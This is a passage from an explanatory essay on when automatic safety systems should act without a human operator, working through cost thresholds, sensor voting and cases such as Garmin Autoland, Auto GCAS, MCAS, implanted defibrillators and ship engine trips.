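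Vigilance devices on trains also require the driver to keep responding, but they normally apply the brakes if he stops. The older "dead man's" pedal stops the train when the driver releases it, but an unconscious driver may slump and hold it down, so a vigilance device requires a new action. Braking is reasonable because a stopped train is usually safe. A towing vessel that cut its engine in a strong current might lose control of its barges, so there is good reason for the alerter to call a person instead.

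Automated cars combine several of these methods. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's help. Under the original version, the driver counts as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. Blinking, deliberate head movement and use of the controls can all count. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts slowing to a stop, ordinarily no sooner than ten seconds after the request. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible throughout, and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged in driving.

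Requiring two signs is sensible because either one alone can mislead. A driver may be daydreaming with open eyes or asleep with a hand on the wheel.

### What an unanswered call is worth

How strongly does silence suggest that nobody can act? Suppose that one alarm in a thousand finds the engineer absent or incapacitated, and that a healthy engineer on duty misses one call in twenty. (These figures are only for illustration.) If he misses each call independently of the others, the probability that he is unable to act after *n* unanswered calls is:

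*P = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05ⁿ)*

After one unanswered call, the probability *P* that no operator is present is about 2 per cent, so the operator is almost certainly busy or out of earshot. *P* rises to 29 per cent after two unanswered calls and 89 per cent after three.

The assumption of independence matters because if the bell is broken, or he is working beside a loud compressor, he will miss all three calls for the same reason. The second and third calls then add almost no information, and the probability stays near 2 per cent. It is therefore better to follow the first bell with a flashing light or an alarm on the bridge than to ring the same bell again.

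If a system mistakenly registers an operator as absent, it may take control from somebody competent, distract them at a critical moment, or send rescuers to a healthy person. The opposite mistake leaves the system waiting for an operator who is not coming, which may use up the time in which it could have prevented the harm.

The right threshold depends on how these costs compare. Call the cost of wrongly taking over *A* and the cost of wrongly waiting *W*. Waiting has an expected cost of *P × W*, and taking over has an expected cost of *(1 − P) × A*. Taking over is therefore the better choice when:

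*P > A ÷ (A + W)*

If waiting wrongly is 99 times as harmful as taking over wrongly, the system should take over once the probability that no operator is present exceeds 1 per cent, and one missed call is enough. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the system should wait for a third missed call. The same number of missed calls can therefore justify an automatic response on one machine but not on another.

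Designers can sometimes avoid having to detect whether an operator is present. The boiler's low-water limiter trips whether or not anyone is there, so it cannot wrongly infer presence or absence. An assistance alarm on a ship can make either mistake, but wrongly inferring absence does little more than wake someone, so even weak evidence of absence is enough to trigger it.

### A landing near Denver

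On 25 October 1999, a Learjet crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and the five others on board. Its pilots had not responded to air traffic controllers for nearly four hours. According to The Air Current, the NTSB concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots. The accident inspired Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, to develop Emergency Autoland, which can choose an airport, fly there, land, brake to a stop and shut down the engines.

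FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives three ways in which the system can activate.

- A pilot in distress or a passenger activates it by hand.
- The system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. It activates if there is no input.
- A separate emergency descent mode takes the aircraft down. The system then makes the same check and activates if there is no input.

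Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also lists prolonged inactivity by the pilot as an automatic trigger.

Combining a sign of danger, low cabin pressure, with a test of the pilot, lack of input, gives stronger evidence of incapacity than either alone, though it is still not certain. Low cabin pressure is a common cause of unconsciousness, but a pilot wearing an oxygen mask may be well. Lack of input is also weak evidence, since a pilot may have little to do during a steady cruise.

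On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, described the flight in a statement quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The aircraft suddenly lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

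On the way, it announced over the radio that it was carrying out an emergency landing because of "pilot incapacitation". Both pilots were conscious.

Early reporting largely accepted the announcement. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* described the automated voice and noted that nobody had released the nature of the incapacitation or the pilot's condition. It also cited a local television report that the fire department was puzzled because neither man needed treatment. Within days of the landing, AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reported that neither pilot had been incapacitated. The operator blamed the mistaken reports entirely on the system's automatic messages.

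According to the aircraft's operator, the pilots chose to leave Autoland on while they monitored the flight, ready to take over if anything went wrong. They were in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function".

This account comes from the pilots' employer, and the pilots themselves had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight. Official statements do little to confirm or contradict it. The FAA said that Autoland had activated, that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that it was investigating. AvBrief reported that the NTSB was still collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

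It is also unclear from the operator's statement when the pilots made their choice. According to the FAA, Autoland follows an emergency descent only if its check detects no pilot input. The pilots may have noticed the check and chosen not to respond, or they may have been too busy with masks and checklists to respond and decided afterwards. In either case, the equipment would have detected much the same thing from two conscious pilots who made no input as from two unconscious ones.

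AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) quotes Garmin as saying that "the system performed as expected". This is compatible with a false announcement of incapacity, because the system's logic treated a lack of input as incapacity. "No pilot response" would have been safer wording because it would have been true whether the pilots were unconscious or busy, and controllers could still have cleared the runway.

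The pilots also had trouble correcting the message. Another pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying they could communicate only on the emergency frequency. The Air Current reports that Garmin had focused mainly on making the system work when the crew could do nothing at all, and had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want during an activation, such as control over the radio.

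The immediate consequences were minor. An emergency crew turned out for two healthy men, and the controller closed the airport for the landing. A similar mistake could be more serious because of the way the FAA certified Autoland. Garmin argued that a flight with no pilot has little chance of ending well, so an emergency system doesn't need to be as reliable as the automatic landing systems on airliners. The FAA generally agreed, and the King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

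That argument is sound if the pilots are unconscious. If they are awake, Autoland should be compared with a landing flown by two qualified people, and it might not be the safer choice. For example, it cannot break off a bad approach and try again, and the flight manual supplement does not mention this. Leaving it on may still have been wise that afternoon, given the ice, the mountains and an unexplained failure. But the certification does not show that it was, because it was granted on the assumption that premise 2 was true.

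Autoland has been activated too few times to estimate how often it gets this wrong. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that it is available on more than 15 aircraft models. As of October 2026, the King Air flight was still its only recorded real-world activation, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. The landing on that flight succeeded, but the announcement about the pilots was wrong.

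### The busy operator and the bystander

Suppose an engineer is holding a leaking valve shut when an alarm goes off across the room. He understands the alarm but cannot reach the panel to respond without letting go of the valve. If the timer treats him as absent and calls a colleague, the mistake does no harm and may help him. If it stops the engine instead, it may undo his work.

A designer can make it easier for the operator to signal his presence, for instance with a button on his radio. But his answer shows only that he is conscious, and he may still fail to fix the problem. If the system has a safe action available, an acknowledgement should delay that action only until the latest moment at which it would still work. After that, the boiler tubes can be damaged whether the operator is busy or unconscious. Premise 2 would therefore be more useful if it were about whether a competent person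 is likely to act in time, instead of whether one is there.

A bystander creates a different problem because a motion detector may count her as an operator. If a cleaner is in the boiler house when the water level starts to fall, no operator is present and premise 2 holds, but the system may wait for her to do something she hasn't been trained to do. The Combustion Engineering Association wants untrained people, and staff whose only job is to monitor alarms, kept out of a boiler house during an emergency unless there is a safe way in, so it would make little sense to treat their presence as protection.

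The opposite mistake is to assume that a room without an operator is empty. This is harmless if the system cuts off a burner, which protects a cleaner in the room as well as the boiler, but dangerous if it floods the room with fire-extinguishing gas. The designer needs separate evidence on whether anyone present can make the decision and whether anyone present could get hurt.

Garmin expected passengers to press the Autoland button after their pilot collapsed, so it designed a touchscreen that lets them talk to air traffic control while keeping their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button. The disconnect button lets a pilot take back control, so a frightened passenger who pressed it could cancel the landing with nobody on board able to fly.

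## False and missed activations

Sensor readings rarely prove that a danger is real. If a boiler's level probe reads low, the water may be low or the probe may be faulty. Premise 3 requires the system to recognise danger "reliably enough", so the designer has to decide how probable the danger must be before the system acts.

Call that probability *p*. Let *H* be the harm that acting would avert if the danger is real, and *F* the cost of acting if it is not. As with an operator who does not answer, the designer compares the expected costs of acting and of holding back. Acting is the better choice when:

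*p > F ÷ (F + H)*

*H* includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If an explosion would cause 200 units of harm and the trip stops half of such explosions, *H* is 100.

Suppose *H* is 100 and *F* is 5, which might suit a factory boiler where a false trip only loses some steam. The threshold is 5 ÷ 105, or about 5 per cent, so the burner should go out even if there is a 94 per cent chance that nothing is wrong. If *F* is 80, as it might be for a ship's engine in a narrow channel, the threshold is 80 ÷ 180, or about 44 per cent. (The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio of *F* to *H* matters.)

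An automatic trip is worth having if it produces fewer than *H ÷ F* false activations for each real one, a limit of 20 on the boiler and 1.25 on the ship. Suppose a real danger arises once in ten years, and a detector that never misses it also gives a false signal every two years. There are then five false trips for each real one. On the boiler, the five false trips cause a total loss of 25, while the real trip prevents a loss of 100. On the ship, the false trips cause a loss of 400 to prevent the same loss of 100, so the owner would be better off with no automatic trip until somebody improves the detector.

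### When nobody can correct the mistake

An operator's absence usually raises *F*. After a false trip, an operator beside the boiler can read the gauge glass, replace the faulty probe and restore steam fairly soon. In an empty boiler house, the lock-out keeps the burner off until somebody arrives, and by then a batch may have spoiled or pipes may have frozen.

The operator's absence also raises *H*. If an operator on the spot would put out the burner in four out of five cases where the limiter failed to, the automatic trip averts only 20 of the 100 on average. With *F* at 5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 25, or 20 per cent. When the operator leaves, *H* rises to 100. If *F* also rises, from 5 to 25, the threshold is 25 ÷ 125, which is still 20 per cent.

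So the system should act more readily when the operator is absent only if absence multiplies *H* by more than it multiplies *F*. That is probably true of most boilers, since a boiler can stay cold until somebody comes. It is less likely to be true of an aircraft, where a wrong manoeuvre that nobody corrects may cause a crash.

### Voting between sensors

Designers can get better evidence by fitting several sensors and combining their signals through voting. In *one-out-of-two* voting, a signal from either sensor can shut down the plant, as with a boiler's two low-water limiters. *Two-out-of-two* voting requires a signal from both sensors, and *two-out-of-three* requires signals from any two of the three.

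Engineers measure missed activations by the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the protection does not work when needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides this probability into four ranges called safety integrity levels. In The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), level 1 runs from 1 failure in 10 demands to 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

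A *dangerous undetected* failure is a fault that would stop a sensor from shutting down the plant and that stays hidden until somebody tests the sensor or a real danger arises. If these faults occur at a rate *λ* and somebody tests the sensor at intervals of *T*, a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average. The chance that a single sensor is out of action is therefore about *λT ÷ 2*.

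If two independent sensors each fail at rate *λ*, the chance that both have failed by time *t* after a test is about *(λt)²*. The average over a test interval *T* is about *(λT)² ÷ 3*. With two-out-of-three voting, the protection fails if any two sensors fail. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high, or about *(λT)²*.

Real sensors are not fully independent. A *common-cause failure* is one cause that disables several supposedly independent channels at once, such as sludge that blocks both level probes or a technician who miscalibrates three sensors in the same way. Engineers usually treat a fixed share of failures, *β*, as having a common cause. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives a general formula that reduces to these:

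- One sensor: *λT ÷ 2*
- One-out-of-two: *((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2*
- Two-out-of-three: *((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2*

The table applies them to a dangerous undetected failure rate of one per million hours, a test every year (8,760 hours) and a common-cause share of 5 per cent. The last column uses Ye's separate formulas for false trips, with assumed values of one false signal per sensor per million hours, the same common-cause share and eight hours per repair.

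| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand | Part due to common cause | False trips a year across 100 boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.00438 (1 in 228) | Does not apply | 0.88 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.000242 (1 in 4,130) | 90% | 1.75 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000288 (1 in 3,470) | 76% | 0.04 |

A second sensor makes a missed activation about 18 times less likely, but doubles the false trips because either sensor can now cause one. This trade-off is worthwhile on a boiler, where *F* is small. Two-out-of-three voting gives slightly less protection but removes about 95 per cent of the false trips a single sensor would cause. Two-out-of-two voting also has few false trips, but it fails on demand about once in 114 times, twice as often as one sensor.

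Common-cause failures account for most of the remaining risk. If the two sensors in a pair were independent, they would fail together about once in 39,000 demands instead of once in 4,130. Adding a third sensor, and letting any one of the three trip the plant, would reduce failures only to about one in 4,560 demands and would cause three times as many false trips as a single sensor.

Testing a sensor more often reduces the chance of failure more than adding a second sensor does. A single sensor tested every week has a failure probability of about 1 in 11,900, which is lower than that of a pair tested once a year. This assumes that the test finds every fault and that the tester leaves the sensor working. The benefit of frequent testing helps to explain why the Combustion Engineering Association wants boiler operators to test their low-water limiters weekly.

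The 5 per cent share may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They suggest 15 per cent for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, whereas the industry's 2013 handbook gave 6 per cent. At 15 per cent, the pair in the table would fail once in about 1,480 demands. The installations varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so an average from elsewhere may be a poor guide to a particular plant.

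Engineers also disagree about how to apply the share to three sensors. The 61508 Association follows an annex to the standard and multiplies the share by 1.5 for two-out-of-three voting, which changes the result in the table to about 1 in 2,540. Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, doubles the share, arguing that three sensors offer more combinations that could share a cause. This changes the result to about 1 in 1,940.

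Better sensors do not help if the valve they trigger sticks. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, the system acts when two of three pressure sensors agree, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. The system fails once in 777 demands, and the valves account for about four-fifths of those failures. With imperfect tests and a larger share of common-cause failures, it fails once in 295 demands. One reason tests are imperfect is that checking that a valve closes may not reveal whether it leaks when closed.

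### What false trips cost

IEC 61508 counts a false activation as a "safe failure" because it normally puts the plant into its safe state, but the label can mislead because a false activation can also be dangerous. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of an airbag that inflates while somebody is driving. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart among the possible effects of a false trip.

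False activations can also lead to missed ones. Ye warns that when a system trips too often, operators lose trust in it and may bypass it, sometimes permanently. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips, but Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore this requirement. Neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for the rate.

An activation can be false even when every sensor is working. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight, and another that correctly detects the flame of a welder's torch. Voting, which requires several detectors to agree, does little to prevent either kind of false activation, because three detectors pointed at the same welder will all detect the same flame. The designer needs a different kind of evidence, such as heat or smoke, or a reason to delay the activation.

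### Auto GCAS and the last moment

The US Air Force had a similar problem with its fighters. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up, may fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of terrain heights and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and climbs.

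FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* comes from a team that is building open-source versions for other aircraft. It lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, for instance, it must inhibit itself, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent.
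3. Avoid ground collisions.

The project ranks the system's main purpose, avoiding ground collisions, last because it says pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. An unexpected climb might also distract or disorient a pilot who had been flying safely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

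Rough arithmetic suggests that making the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) trigger earlier could cause more accidents than it prevents. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. An earlier trigger could therefore prevent at most another 2 per cent. If the extra nuisance activations led pilots to switch the system off on one flight in twenty, nearly 5 per cent of the collisions would happen because it was off.

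Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so being close to a hillside is weak evidence of danger. According to AFRL, Auto GCAS therefore begins its recovery "at the last instant". By then few conscious pilots would still be heading for the ground, so the danger is very likely real. Waiting also means the system doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is conscious, because the same climb is right either way.

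*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives engineers a way to check whether a system waited until the last instant. In a nuisance-free recovery, at least one control input must reach its maximum allowable value before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler pull would have been enough, the system acted too early. Waiting this long leaves a thin margin, as in the boiler's latest-moment calculation, and an error in the terrain map could use it up.

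Before fitting the system, the Air Force tested it in 103 evaluation flights, with 1,670 automatic climbs and no failures by the autumn of 2010, according to Air Combat Command. If the true failure rate were 1 in 557, 1,670 successes in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The tests are therefore good evidence that failures are rarer than that, provided that the test dives resembled real emergencies. They are weaker evidence about nuisance activations, which depend on how pilots fly on ordinary missions.

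AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's count is safer to use because Lockheed Martin sells the system. Nobody can prove that a particular pilot would have died, but because Auto GCAS triggers late, the claim is more believable than it would be for a system that stepped in ten seconds earlier.

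Auto GCAS has been on the F-35 since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Light aircraft are harder to protect because they cannot climb as steeply. *FAA VAIL Project* describes a choice of at least three climbing manoeuvres for them: straight ahead, left or right. An FAA-sponsored evaluation of a light-aircraft version designed at NASA measured both nuisance activations and protection.

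### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. The airliner had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the other. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

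MCAS was more a flight-control function than a protective system. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s close to a stall. A missed activation would probably have done little harm on most flights, because the pilots could lower the nose themselves, but a false one could destroy the aircraft. If *H* is 5 and *F* is 100, the threshold for activation is about 95 per cent, and a reading from a single sensor with no cross-check is poor evidence that this threshold has been met.

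Boeing had effectively set *F* much lower because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it quickly. Both crews were awake and at the controls, but neither saved its aircraft. Designers who rely on operators to correct false activations therefore need evidence that operators can do so, just as they would if they relied on operators to prevent harm.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This resembles two-out-of-two voting, which reduces false activations but allows more missed ones. That tradeoff suits MCAS because a false activation is more harmful than a missed one. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong, but it is sufficient reason to keep MCAS off.

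### A defibrillator that waits longer

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and treats a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid pacing or an electric shock. It has to act alone because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. It can misclassify a harmless fast heartbeat as dangerous and shock a patient who is awake.

Arthur Moss and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups to test different thresholds in a trial called MADIT-RIT, which they reported in 2012. The first group's devices had conventional settings and began treatment at 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. The second group's devices acted only at 200 beats a minute or more. The third group's devices still responded from 170, but waited 60 seconds at rates below 200 and 12 seconds at rates from 200 to 249.

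Over an average of 1.4 years, 20 per cent of the conventional group received inappropriate therapy, compared with 4 per cent of the high-rate group and 5 per cent of the delayed group. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the high-rate group received inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.21) and died from any cause at less than half the rate (hazard ratio 0.45).

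Only 16 patients died in the high-rate group and 34 in the conventional group, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating and suggests that the pacing itself may have harmed some patients. If so, *F* was larger than doctors had assumed, and the old threshold was too low even by their own reasoning.

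The devices set to intervene less readily also gave fewer *appropriate* treatments, meaning those for a rhythm correctly identified as abnormal, yet patients did no worse. The College infers that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop by themselves. A device can therefore detect an abnormal rhythm correctly and still treat it unnecessarily, so the number of successful treatments is a poor measure of lives saved. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a review of wearable defibrillators, argues that across the whole field, ending a fast rhythm does not show that the patient would have died of it.

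Other trials support waiting. In PREPARE, longer detection and less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17 per cent to 9 per cent, without more fainting from abnormal rhythms. ADVANCE III compared a device that needed 18 fast beats out of 24 with one that needed 30 out of 40, a kind of voting in which successive heartbeats replace separate sensors. At 200 beats a minute, the longer rule takes at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. It reduced inappropriate shocks, again without more fainting.

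A device can wait only a limited time before acting. In MADIT-RIT, even the delayed group's devices acted after 2.5 seconds when the heart rate was 250 beats a minute or more.

### Cars that brake for nothing

Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was also meant to deal with false alarms, but in Tempe the car had only 1.2 seconds left before the collision. A defibrillator can wait a minute for a slower rhythm to settle, but a car that has detected an imminent collision seldom has a second to spare. Its designers therefore have to reduce false alarms by improving the evidence the car acts on.

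On the road, a missed activation of automatic braking may kill a pedestrian, and a false activation on a motorway may cause the car behind to hit the one that braked. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so even one false stop per million miles would mean three million false stops a year if every vehicle had automatic braking.

Good figures for the rate of false activations are hard to find. In February 2022, US regulators opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Complaints are a weak measure of the rate because many drivers never complain, some may misjudge what happened, and complaint counts don't show how many miles other cars drove without trouble.

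Many cars now recognise vehicles and pedestrians with a neural network, which is software trained on many labelled images. This can reduce both kinds of error, because a good network distinguishes a person from a signpost far better than a simple radar does. But the network's errors do not fit the voting formulas, which assume that hardware fails at random and at a known rate. A network that mistakes a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one is likely to do so every time. A second camera running the same network would probably make the same mistake, so the common-cause share for that error could be close to 100 per cent. Radar gives more independent evidence, though it has trouble with metal objects such as overhead signs.

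Engineers also need real probabilities to set the decision threshold. A network may give objects a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" when only six in ten of them are pedestrians. Engineers therefore have to compare the network's scores with what was actually on the road first. The relationship they find may not hold in weather or on streets that were rare in the training images.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. It requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and to vehicles ahead. The standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. These are sensible checks for two known weaknesses,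 but a car could pass both and still brake for other false triggers, such as a painted image of a cyclist.

The rule's future is unsettled. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied petitioners' other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. In January 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of the November amendments.

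The original deadline for carmakers was September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

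## When the protective action is itself dangerous

A protective system can correctly detect a danger and still make things worse by acting on it. Premise 4, that acting leaves people safer than not acting, therefore depends on what happens after the system trips.

Shutting off a boiler's burner is usually safe because the burner is the source of the danger, the boiler stays where it is when the flame goes out, and the factory can normally wait for its steam.

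A ship's engine can overheat or explode, but the crew needs it to avoid other hazards. Stopping it leaves the ship still moving and much harder to steer, because a rudder works best in the stream of water that the propeller drives past it.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and may have to fly many miles to a runway before it is safe. Airliner designers generally let the pilots decide whether to shut down a burning engine, partly because its thrust may still be useful just after take-off. A car can stop within seconds, but stopping in a traffic lane makes it an obstacle to the vehicles behind.

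Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can deal with a fault by stopping, as a burner can, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working after one. An automatic landing system has to be fail-operational once it has taken over from an unconscious pilot, since nobody may be able to fly the aircraft if the system switches off during the descent.

What the trip protects also matters. A boiler's low-water cut-off protects the people nearby as well as the metal. CERN's beam extraction mainly protects the accelerator, and losing a beam puts nobody at risk. Many trips on a ship's engine also mainly protect the machinery, but stopping the engine can endanger the crew, other ships and people ashore.

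### Damgracht: a false alarm in a channel

On 21 August 2022, the cargo ship Damgracht was entering Sabine Pass, near Port Arthur, Texas, when an oil mist detector stopped its main engine. An overheated bearing or piston can turn lubricating oil into an explosive mist inside the crankcase, the casing around the crankshaft. The detector shines infrared light through air drawn from the crankcase and stops the engine immediately if the air is too cloudy.

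The NTSB's *Collision between Cargo Ship Damgracht and Cargo Ship AP Revelin* (2023) reports that the Damgracht's engine stopped at about 10:43, when the outbound AP Revelin was half a mile away in a channel some 800 feet wide. The Damgracht began to veer to port. Its pilot ordered the rudder hard to starboard, but the rudder could not correct the turn because the propeller was no longer driving water past it. The bow thruster, which pushes the bow sideways, had also stopped because it took its power from the main engine.

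The ships collided at about 10:45. By about 10:46, the chief engineer had found the bearing temperatures and crankcase pressure normal, wiped the detector, reset it and restarted the engine. This took him about three minutes, but the ships collided after only two. The collision injured nobody but did an estimated $3.4 million of damage to the AP Revelin.

The NTSB concluded that the detector had probably sensed water vapour, according to gCaptain (2023). The crew had replaced a failed gasket the night before, in very humid weather, and the failure had probably let cooling water into the oil. The detector's manufacturer had warned of false alarms from humidity in 2007, before the ship was built.

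The same engine had tripped the previous afternoon because its cooling water really had overheated. That time, alarms sounded before the trip and the crew reduced the load. The captain then used the ship's remaining momentum to steer out of the channel and anchor. A trip in a channel can end harmlessly if the crew has some warning and a safe place to steer the ship.

The detector had no override switch, and adding one could be dangerous. The pilot on the bridge couldn't tell whether the mist was real. If it had been, keeping the engine running could have killed the chief engineer, who was standing near it when the alarm sounded. A better remedy might be for the system to check the detector's reading against the bearing temperatures and crankcase pressure, as the chief engineer did, but within seconds. Its designers would have to show that these temperatures and pressures reveal a real hot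 spot in time.

### Viking Sky: three correct trips

The cruise ship Viking Sky lost propulsion and steering in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019, with 1,374 people on board. It drifted to within an estimated ship's length of running aground. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) explains how three accurate protection systems together left the ship without power.

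The ship had four diesel generators, one of them out of service. The lubricating oil level in the tanks for the other three was too low, and as the ship pitched and rolled, the suction pipes drew in air. Oil pressure fell, and the protection systems shut down all three.

The oil pressure really was low, so premise 3 held. But the oil shortage affected every running generator, so having three gave little protection. An automatic shutdown that is sensible while two other generators are running may be disastrous when the generator is the only one still running.

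About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds, and the alarm system did not separate the critical ones from the rest. The engineers had never practised recovering from a full blackout without a standby generator. They needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working, with enough power to make 1 to 5 knots. The first helicopter and the first tug both arrived after the ship would have grounded without propulsion.

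Even so, it is not clear that the engines should have kept running. A diesel engine without oil pressure can soon destroy its bearings, so continuing to run might have wrecked all three generators. The fourth was out of service, and the crew needed the three that had tripped to get the ship moving again.

The 14 recommendations in the NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) cover subjects such as the design of the oil tanks, the gauges, the alarms and the rules for approving ships. None would remove or delay the low-pressure trip. The best chance to prevent the accident came earlier, when somebody could have added oil. Alarms for low oil level had sounded during the voyage, but the engineers had gradually lost confidence in the remote gauges and did not believe the alarms were accurate. The NSIA also concluded that the ship should not have left Tromsø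 with a generator out of service.

### Nenita: an override the pilot did not know about

Slowing an engine is less drastic than stopping it, but it can also leave a ship unable to steer. On 19 November 2016, the bulk carrier Nenita was going down the Columbia River in Washington State, fully loaded with soybeans. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of Bulk Carrier Nenita* (2018), the cooling jacket on one engine cylinder cracked and began to leak. When the water leaving that cylinder passed 95°C, the control system began to cut the engine's speed from about 90 revolutions a minute to below 30.

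The pilot had been running the engine fast to push more water past the rudder. As the ship slowed from 11 knots to about 6, he ordered larger and larger rudder movements, until the ship no longer responded. It ran aground about 15 minutes after the failure. The damage came to about $4 million, and no one was injured.

Just before the grounding, the engine briefly sped up to about 65 revolutions a minute ahead. The NTSB thought somebody had most likely overridden or bypassed the slowdown. The pilot did not know that was possible. He had asked repeatedly for more power, but the master was discussing the fault with the engine room in a language the pilot did not understand.

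An override is of little use if the pilot does not know the ship has one. The Columbia River Pilots have since added a line to the card they give each master to record whether the ship has an emergency override. The card also requires the bridge team to speak English in pilotage waters. An earlier override might not have prevented the grounding, because it is uncertain how long the damaged engine could have run at higher power.

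### Dali: what the engine trip did

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire in a switchboard. A few seconds after that blackout, the engine shut down automatically and the ship lost propulsion.

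| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | The low-voltage supply fails, which stops the steering pumps and the engine's cooling-water pumps |
| 01:25:08 | The main engine shuts down automatically because cooling-water pressure is low |
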